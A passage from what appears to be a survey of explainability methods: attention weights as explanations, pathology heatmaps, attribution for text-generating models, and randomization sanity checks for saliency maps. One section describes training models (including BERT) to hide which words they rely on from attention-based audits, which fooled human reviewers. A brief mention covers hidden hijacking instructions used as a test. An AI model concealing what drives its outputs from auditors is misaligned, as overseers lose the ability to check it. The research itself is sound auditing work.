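| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simpler model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler model, weights from the recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
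| Simpler model, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model on every task, and on film reviews the adversarial weights did worse than equal weights. The diabetes figure is harder to interpret because the classifier that supplied the adversarial weights had an F1 of only 0.690. Trained attention therefore tends to pick out useful words. But a word's usefulness to a second model is closer to a measure of informativeness than of faithfulness, since the recurrent classifier may not have relied on that word for its prediction.

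### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also changed the weights through training, but with a more practical aim. They wanted a model to seem to ignore certain words while still using them. To the usual training loss they added a penalty:

R = −λ·log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)

The penalty is zero if those words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. For models with several heads, Pruthi and colleagues penalised either the average over heads or, in case an auditor checked the heads one by one, the head that gave those words the most attention.

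They chose tasks in which the hidden words were known to matter. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in a data set where most surgeons were men. The table gives results for BERT with the penalty on the highest head. "Attention" is the largest share that any head gave to the hidden words.

| Task and hidden words | Accuracy without the words | Normal training: accuracy, attention | With penalty: accuracy, attention |
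|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, gender words | 95.0% | 97.2%, 99.7% | 97.1%, under 0.001% |
| Gender of the subject, pronouns | 72.8% | 100%, 99.7% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment, the whole review (an unrelated sentence follows it) | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.7%, under 0.01% |
| Admission from reference letters, rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7%, 28.9% | 76.7%, 0.6% |

In the sentiment task, the penalised model gave almost no attention to the review but still classified it correctly nine times out of ten. Without the review, it could only have guessed. Smaller models could not always stay accurate this way, and a recurrent classifier lost 16 percentage points on the same task.

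Pruthi and colleagues found two ways simpler models got round the penalty. A recurrent network can copy information from a pronoun into the hidden states of neighbouring words. One such classifier still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time when its attention on pronouns was set to zero after training. A model that cannot mix information between words before the attention layer can lengthen the vectors of the penalised words to make up for their small weights. The correction by Kobayashi and colleagues takes vector lengths into account, so it would reveal the lengthening but not the copying.

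Three graduate students then looked at biographies in which the highlights showed the attention weights of occupation classifiers that all relied on gender. With ordinary attention, the students suspected that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they suspected this for none of them, yet rated the highlights almost as trustworthy (2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 3.00). Attention from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training also hid the gender words, but it often concentrated on a single uninformative word and scored only 1.00. The sample of three students is very small, though they agreed almost perfectly.

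The experiment shows that low attention on a word does not prove that the model ignores it. These models had a special training objective, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training hides which words a model uses. An auditor who relies on attention maps therefore has to know how the developer trained the model.

### What each side requires of an explanation

The argument from alternative weights holds only if a prediction has one correct explanation, or a few similar ones. Otherwise, "waste" and "was" could each belong to a sufficient explanation of the same output. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility, but maintain that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them.

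Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention relies on a weaker sense of "explanation", which can mean a plausible account or a partial view of the calculation. They concede that researchers who want the one true, faithful explanation should hesitate to use attention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a study of legal prediction, adopts their position and treats attention over the sentences of a case as a useful explanation. It also removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the prediction changes, a test that the weaker sense alone would not require.

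Other results do not depend on whether explanations must be unique. The weak agreement between attention and leave-one-out concerns the weights that the model actually computed. This evidence is only as reliable as leave-one-out, which misses a word's importance if another word makes up for its loss, and Jain and Wallace do not claim that leave-one-out is the correct measure. The shuffling experiment shows that the output often depends little on how a classifier distributes its attention, and training with equal weights supported the same conclusion on several tasks. Both sides' experiments therefore suggest that the recurrent network had already done most of the processing needed for the prediction before the attention layer.

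*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites 2022 work arguing that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), the dispute led researchers to propose many fixes, such as making attention sparse or guiding it during training. The same paper reports that Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist.

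### From one attention layer to many heads

Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out. The correlations from 2019 are therefore weak evidence of how large the problem is in a present-day language model. The objection about mixing applies even more strongly to such a model, because every layer of a transformer mixes tokens again. Pruthi and colleagues' result also holds for at least one transformer, BERT, although they blocked attention between the hidden words and the rest of the text.

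The test that replaces learned attention weights with equal ones is harder to apply to transformers. In a recurrent classifier, words exchange information before the attention layer, so the classifier can do without learned weights. In a transformer, tokens exchange information only through attention, so equal weights in every head would stop the model from selecting what to pass between them. A large drop in accuracy would therefore not show that any particular attention map is faithful.

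Different attention weights can also produce the same output within a single head. Suppose three tokens have the values (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both give the output (1, 1), so later layers receive the same input in either case. Such alternatives always exist when there are at least two more tokens than entries in a value vector.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention as an explanation is incorrect. They compute "efficient attention", which isolates the components of an attention matrix that affect the model's output. They report that it provides minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for that output in language tasks that require context. Their defense applies to these processed weights, whereas most published maps show the raw ones.

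Attention sinks are another problem for raw attention maps. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that this token's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than is typical for the same head. It calls it a "category error" to treat the largest weights as a uniform signal of relevance, especially for methods that keep the top 8 to 32 tokens.

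Correcting for short vectors may not show what a sink does. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes two mechanisms that produce the same bright stripe on an attention map. In one, as with BERT's separator, the sink's value is close to zero, so attending to it changes almost nothing. In the other, the value is substantial, and the sink distributes shared information to many tokens. Because the two look the same in the attention weights, the researchers directly altered the values and the attention in vision transformers.

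*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026) reports a finding that closely resembles the shuffling result of 2019. In the models it examines, which answer questions about images, some image tokens act as sinks. Removing such a sink in the models with full attention shifted its attention to a sink in the text, not to the object in question. The attention map changed while the answers stayed nearly the same, which matters for any method that uses the map to crop an image or locate an object.

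Combining attention weights across heads is a separate difficulty. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues that found the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) finds a plain average over heads unreliable and instead learns how much to count each head by removing parts of the input and observing the effect. The resulting attributions match those of much slower removal methods. Attention weights can evidently contain useful information about a transformer's output, but this method had to measure effects on the output to extract it.

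### Attention heatmaps in pathology

Pathologists often see attention maps when they review software that classifies tissue. A digital slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the software cuts it into patches and turns each patch into a vector. An attention layer weights the vectors, and a classifier predicts the diagnosis from their weighted sum. This design, called attention-based multiple instance learning, needs only one label per slide for training, and the weights it already computes can be displayed as a heatmap.

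*Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020) converts the weights to percentiles and colours each patch by its percentile. Percentiles show the order of the weights but not their size, so even a slide with nearly equal weights will have strongly coloured patches. The simplest designs process each patch separately before the attention layer, which avoids the mixing that was a problem in the recurrent classifiers, but designs with a transformer mix the patches first.

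Even without mixing, a patch's attention weight does not show whether the patch counts for or against the prediction. Suppose three patches have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and would score −1, 4 and 2 for "tumour" by themselves. Multiplying each weight by its score gives contributions of −0.6, 1.2 and 0.2, so the patch that is brightest on the attention map is evidence against a tumour. *Beyond attention* (2023) raises this objection and combines each patch's attention with a prediction for that patch.

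Some papers interpret the maps more generously. *Interpretable histopathology-based prediction of disease relevant features in Inflammatory Bowel Disease biopsies* (2023) takes a weight near 1 to mean that the patch contributes heavily to the prediction, and compares the maps with a pathologist's comments. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) presents attention scores as a way to identify the patches most relevant to the diagnosis, and shows a map next to a pathologist's outline of the tumour.

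A map that agrees with a pathologist is plausible, but the classifier may still have relied on something else. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) reports that pathologists confirmed its maps were consistent with tumour regions, but describes this as qualitative evidence, not pixel-level validation. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) goes further and states that attention maps do not faithfully represent how the model makes decisions.

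In *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) planted spurious features in slides by altering some patches so that the alterations correlated with the slide's label. They then trained models on these slides and checked whether the attention maps highlighted the altered patches. The maps generally highlighted the relevant regions, but their reliability depended on the type and number of planted features, so a map that reveals one artefact may miss another.

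*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 studies and finds that researchers mostly judge heatmaps by looking at them. The survey treats attention as evidence of association only. Before claiming that a region drove a prediction, it recommends altering the region and measuring the effect, preferably by blurring it or filling it with neighbouring tissue, because a blank square doesn't resemble anything on a real slide. It also recommends comparing the maps with regions marked by experts, checking them across scanners and hospitals, and reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together.

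## How are input maps made for models that write text?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, chooses one and adds it to the text. Any of the gradient or attention methods can explain a single step, with the chosen token in place of the class. But a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt consists of 200 predictions, each with its own map. The last map covers 1,199 tokens, including 199 that the model wrote.

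### Why this token and not another?

The size of the vocabulary makes even a single map hard to read. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) point out that picking one token from tens of thousands determines part of speech, number, tense and meaning at once, and that an ordinary map mixes the evidence for all of these. After "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 predicts "barking", and gradient times input gives the highest score to "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit it equally well, so its high score doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than one of those.

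Contrastive attribution asks why the model predicted one token, the target t, instead of another, the foil f. It takes the gradient of the difference between their scores:

g(xᵢ) = ∂(Sₜ − S_f)/∂xᵢ

The difference Sₜ − S_f equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so the other tokens in the vocabulary drop out. For gradient times input, the contrastive map is simply the target's map minus the foil's. Here are made-up attributions for "The keys to the cabinet ___", where the correct verb is "are":

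| Word | Map for "are" | Map for "is" | "are" instead of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| cabinet | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

The map for "are" alone marks both nouns almost equally. The contrast shows that "keys" favours the plural, while "cabinet" slightly favours the singular. Most of the 0.9 for "cabinet" supported both verbs. The map also depends on the foil. In the dog example, "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking".

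Yin and Neubig tested the maps on pairs of sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the deciding word, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally matched these words better than ordinary maps, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. The test assumes that the models follow the grammatical rule. If a model used some other cue, a faithful map would score badly.

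When there is no obvious foil (an alternative token to compare with the predicted one), a gradient map can instead explain the whole next-token distribution or the model's uncertainty. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers maps for both. In tests that removed tokens from the input of six language models, these maps outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set.

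### Contrasts on real errors

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used contrasts to study the mistakes of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. They computed the maps with AttnLRP, the relevance method for transformers. Four other language models proposed the first wrong token in each failed answer, and human annotators checked the proposals that at least two of the models agreed on. The foil had to put the answer back on a correct course when it replaced the wrong token.

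Most failures had no such pair. Tan and colleagues found one for 40.7% of the failures in mathematics, but for only 17.0% to 20.8% of those in coding, instruction following and tool use. Where a pair existed, the input map alone showed a recognisable fault in most cases outside mathematics. In one example, the prompt forbade commas and the smallest model was about to write one. Its map gave the word "commas" no weight against the comma, while a larger model's map gave it some. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to prevent the error, which suggests that the words the maps scored highly did affect the output.

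Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. For example, one model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with 0 instead of 1. This is a calculation error, so marking words in the prompt cannot locate it. Tan and colleagues also note that a contrast at a single token misses errors that build up over several steps.

### From one token to a sentence

Users usually want to explain a statement, not a token. The usual approach keeps the text that the model wrote and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

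log P(Y | X) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The log-probability of a statement Y given a prompt X is a single number, so one backward pass yields a gradient map for the whole statement. A few tokens may dominate this number. Suppose a statement has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and removing a passage from the prompt lowers only the second, to 0.01. The statement's log-probability then falls by log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 3.9.

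*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise in gradients can accumulate over many steps of generation. Removing parts of the text requires no gradients but can leave the rest incoherent.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove whole sentences. Their method estimates which parts of a supplied document led a model to write a given statement:

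1. Split the document into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random set of sources, keeping each with a probability of one half, and compute the probability p that the model would still write the statement. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
3. Convert each p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these values from which sources were present. As in LIME, its weights are the attributions.

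In one example, ContextCite used 32 runs to estimate weights for a document's 98 sentences, whereas leaving out each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. Normally, 32 runs would not be enough to determine 98 weights. They were enough here because only a handful of sentences usually matter to a statement, and ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.

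Removing random sets also detects repeated facts, which leave-one-out misses. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the converted probability is 3 if at least one is present and −3 if neither is. With random removal, the average is 3 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is absent. The same is true of the second, so an ordinary linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 3. The fit is imperfect because it predicts a drop of 3 when only one of the two is missing, while the actual value does not change.

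Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the statement's log-probability fell when they removed the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradient size and similarity of meaning. Average attention came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi. In another test, they hid instructions in the document that hijacked the response, so they knew what had caused it. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

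An input map shows which parts of the input led the model to write a statement, but those parts may not support it. If a model misinterprets a sentence and writes something false as a result, that sentence should score highly. A sentence that does support the statement may score close to zero because the model learned the same fact in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that models' ability to write plausible text from their training limited the effect of removing sentences for every method it compared.

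### Learning how much to trust each head

ContextCite needs new runs for every response. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, performs removals only during a training phase and afterwards reads its attributions from the attention weights. A source's score is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to source s, averaged over the tokens of the statement, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one head gives sources A and B attention of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks B first, by 0.45 to 0.35. If removals show that the first head deserves a coefficient of 1 and the second only 0.1, A leads by 0.61 to 0.18.

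AT2 learns the coefficients from 2,000 example responses. For each response, it performs 32 random removals, blocking all attention to the chosen tokens. It then adjusts the coefficients until the scores of the remaining sources predict the statement's probability as well as possible. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, the same number as running ContextCite with 32 removals on 2,000 responses. After training, an attribution for Llama-3.1-8B takes less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

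AT2 did about as well as the slower removal methods, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned on the task itself. AT2 learns from removal, and the tests also used removal to judge the scores, so they show that AT2 is a good, faster way to estimate influence as measured by removal. A user who doubts that measure has no more reason to trust AT2 than ContextCite.

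### When the answer draws on written reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* applied AT2 to one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, with the sentences of its reasoning as additional sources, and obtained similarly good results. Such a map treats the reasoning as part of the input, which can hide the role of the prompt.

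For example, suppose a user tells a model that Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "12". If a researcher masks the "3" in the prompt but keeps the reasoning, the probability of the answer might fall only from 0.99 to 0.95, a drop of 0.04 in log-probability, because the model can copy the answer from its reasoning. But the probability of the "3" in the reasoning might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 2.2. A prompt map for the answer alone would be almost blank, although the answer depends on the prompt through the reasoning.

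Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, observe that researchers usually add up each generated token's direct map to the prompt, which leaves out the prompt's indirect influence through earlier generated text. Their method, CAGE, makes a map for each generated sentence that covers the prompt and all earlier sentences. It sets negative values to zero, rescales each map to add up to 1, and multiplies the resulting values along every route back to the prompt, much as attention rollout does across layers.

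In the pen example, suppose 0.8 of the answer comes from the reasoning, 0.1 from "3" and 0.1 from "pens", and the reasoning comes half from "3" and half from "4". The direct map omits "4". CAGE gives "3" a share of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, "4" a share of 0.4 and "pens" 0.1. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40% over direct maps. But CAGE cannot show evidence against an answer. And because the shares always add up to 1, it attributes the whole answer to the prompt even if the model recalled it from training.

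*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the idea to models that reason about images, where a patch can affect the answer directly or through the words the model has written about it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* is closer to AT2. It learns to estimate the effect of image regions from attention, so a map can appear while the model is still reasoning.

Other researchers study which reasoning steps matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found that a few sentences had an outsized influence on what followed, typically those in which the model planned or backtracked. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate each step's influence on later ones using a number of forward passes proportional to the number of steps. A high score shows that the answer depends on a step's tokens,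 but not that the model uses them with the meaning a reader would give them. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, the English interpretation of the same tokens.

### Mapping the whole response

A prompt map can also explain the reasoning and the answer together. In the pen example, masking the "3" lowers their combined log-probability by at least 2.2, so the "3" shows up clearly on the map. But the map also credits words that mattered only to a digression in the reasoning. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* reports that only a small part of a long chain of reasoning contributes meaningfully to the answer.

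Explaining a long response token by token also takes a lot of computation. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced FlashTrace in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. It handles many output tokens together, then traces influence back through the reasoning. They report that it runs more than 130 times as fast as earlier methods.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen words masked, keeping the response the same. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the masked words, using DeepLIFT's ratios instead of slopes. When an attention weight and a value both change, the method splits their joint effect equally. For example, if a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and a value from 1 to 5, their product rises by 1.8. The value gets its change times the average weight, 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the weight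 gets its change times the average value, 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The final scores satisfy completeness and can be negative.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B. In one set of tasks, the model had to retrieve two, four or eight of the facts hidden in a long text. The table shows the percentage of tokens in the relevant sentences that were among the top-scoring 10% of input tokens.

| Method | 2 facts | 4 facts | 8 facts |
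|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the input | 39.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| AttnLRP | 21.5 | 20.4 | 7.6 |
| FlashTrace | 46.3 | 39.6 | 7.7 |
| DeltaTrace | 67.2 | 47.2 | 13.6 |

Choosing tokens at random would find about 10% on average, so with eight facts most methods did worse than chance and DeltaTrace did only slightly better. The measure may be too strict, since the sentences contain words the model doesn't need and the limit stayed at 10% as the number of relevant sentences grew, but neither reason explains scores below chance. The methods did similarly poorly on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, where DeltaTrace found 14.6% and FlashTrace found 10.7%.

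The maps did better on questions that require a chain of facts. With Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace found every supporting sentence for 46 of 48 such questions, compared with 28 for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace also had the best result on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that masked high-scoring words and measured how the response's probability changed. That test probably favours DeltaTrace, because it masks words with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline.

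## Does a map reflect what the model has learned?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but backpropagation still produces a map for it. If a method's map of a bird looks the same after someone randomizes the network's weights, the map can't show why the trained network recognized the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to design two tests, one that randomizes the network's weights and one that randomizes its training labels.

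### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces the weights of a trained network's top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. It then randomizes the lower layers one at a time, from the top down, until no trained weights remain, producing a new map at each stage. Adebayo and colleagues ran it on Inception v3 in 17 stages, and on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

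Randomizing the model's weights changed plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when every weight was random. Randomizing one layer at a time gave similar results. How much Grad-CAM maps changed depends partly on the measure used to compare them. On one measure of image similarity, Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those from guided backpropagation.

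In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution remained similar. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 1, −2, 6 and −9 before randomization and 1, 2, −6 and −9 afterwards. A map of absolute values looks the same both times, with a rank correlation of 1, but the rank correlation of the signed values is only 0.2.

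The label test compares a properly trained network with one trained on the same images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. A large network can memorise these labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each shuffled-label network until it matched more than 95% of its training labels, though it did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially between the two networks, and Grad-CAM's highlights became more disconnected with shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but still gave most of the digit positive relevance. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained clear enough that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate maps.

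### Edges, inputs and rebuilt images

An edge detector is a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier and no training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some saliency maps of the same photographs, especially those from guided backpropagation. Because edges include an object's outline, an edge detector's output can look like an explanation of the class.

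Convolution by itself can make a gradient map highlight edges. Suppose a network slides the untrained filter (2, −3, 2) along a row of pixels, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The row's brightness jumps from 1 to 5. Where the brightness is even, every ReLU is on and each pixel's gradient is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. At the first bright pixel, the filter's output is 2 × 1 − 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 = −3, so that ReLU is off. The gradient becomes 4 at that pixel and −1 at each of its neighbors, which marks the edge. In deep networks with random weights, however, the plain gradient looks like noise, so this effect alone does not explain why some maps change little when the weights are randomized.

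Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, which puts the image into the map whatever the gradient is, so the map can still resemble the original after the model's weights are randomized. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed Integrated Gradients with and without this multiplication. Without it, the maps of photographs looked random from the third stage of randomization, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half as high as with it. For a BERT model that classified film reviews, both versions changed after randomization. This may be because embeddings have less visible structure than photographs, and because adding up the values within each word lets positive and negative ones cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps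 with and without the multiplication.

Guided backpropagation has no such factor, but it can partly rebuild the image from the network's filters. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove this for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Each small patch of the image activates only the filters whose weights point roughly in the direction of the patch's pixel values. Guided backpropagation adds up the weights of these filters, using only positive multipliers. In the sum, the random differences between filters average out and their shared resemblance to the patch remains, whichever class the user has chosen. The plain gradient also uses negative multipliers, so the resemblance cancels out and only noise remains.

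This works because each filter covers only a few pixels. For colour patches of 3×3 pixels, on the order of a thousand filters are enough to reconstruct the image closely. In one experiment, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons. Deconvolution needs max-pooling to produce the same effect.

In a trained network, the reconstruction is partial because the learned filters screen out some patches, such as those without edges. A guided-backpropagation map can therefore depend on training but hardly at all on the class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided-backpropagation and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same.

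Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produce maps that barely depend on the class being explained, for a different reason. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined rules that pass back only positive relevance. At each layer, these rules multiply the relevances by a matrix of non-negative shares, and over many layers different starting points converge on the same result. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 0.6 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.4 to the second, and the second passes on 0.3 and 0.7. After three layers, relevance that started entirely on the first neuron is split 0.44 to 0.56, and relevance that started entirely on the second is split 0.42 to 0.58.

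| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" (1, 0) | Starting from "dog" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.300, 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.480, 0.520 | 0.390, 0.610 |
| 5 | 0.430, 0.570 | 0.428, 0.572 |

After five layers, the maps for "cat" and "dog" are practically identical. In VGG-16, a positive-only rule likewise gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Maps from commonly used versions of the αβ-rule, which include some negative relevance, also converged. Of the methods with modified backward rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided this convergence. The basic LRP rule, which doesn't treat positive and negative signs separately, also avoids it because it amounts to gradient times input in a ReLU network. A claim that "LRP" passes or fails therefore needs to specify the rule.

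*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists failed randomization tests as the characteristic fault of modified backward rules. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading the maps these rules produce as showing the input information that the network used, instead of as scores for parts of the input. Under that interpretation, a brighter pixel is not necessarily more important.

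### Objections to the randomization tests

A map may stay the same because the images in the task contain little else to highlight. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map for any network that responds to the image will probably highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on only part of the image. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another task, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label.

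Guided backpropagation passed these tests. Its maps marked the digit or the shape depending on the task, and the espresso but not the baboon, while maps for a random network marked both photographs. The method therefore reflects some of what a network learns. But these tests compared networks with different training, which may screen out different patches. They don't show that guided backpropagation can separate two classes within one network, where Nie and colleagues found that it fell short.

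The result can also depend on the network's architecture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the weight test to three networks that locate objects in photographs. Guided backpropagation's maps changed clearly for EfficientDet-D0. This network has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient. For Faster R-CNN, randomizing the weights produced a checkerboard pattern that kept the similarity score high even as the pattern moved across the image. The study used only 15 photographs, but the absence of ReLUs explains the EfficientDet result regardless of the sample.

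Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They point out that a map of pure noise would get one of the best scores, since it does not resemble the original map. The scattered noise in plain gradient maps therefore improves the gradient method's score.

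Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay blank on the map. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups contain equal numbers of neurons, and every activation in one is at least ten times any in the other. By their formula, if the strong group raises the input of a neuron with random weights, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of raising it by as much. In networks with residual (or skip) connections, even the output may stay similar to the original. When they randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones.

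These arguments weaken the evidence from the early stages of the weight test, but they don't explain why guided backpropagation still reproduces the picture at the last stage, when no trained layer is left. But guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred highlighted patches and measured the effect on the output. They acknowledge that blurred images are partly implausible inputs, so this test has weaknesses too.

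Binder and colleagues accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check. A map that passes depends on the network's weights, but it could still be meaningless speckle. If a map fails, it can't be used to tell the trained network from a random one on that task, which is reason enough not to use it to find faults in that network. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the test may be too weak to separate the many methods that pass.

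### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Random networks are very different from those an engineer would deploy. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that all worked well but had learned different things about a watermark. The study used three versions of a collection of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the confounded version, a translucent logo with text covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version, the logo appeared on half of each, so its presence gave no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks.

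The table shows how well the resulting networks separated the classes, measured as the percentage chance that a network scores a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

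The confounded networks had learned to rely on the watermark, since their performance fell from 92.3 to 79.0 when it no longer indicated a dog. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three kinds of image.

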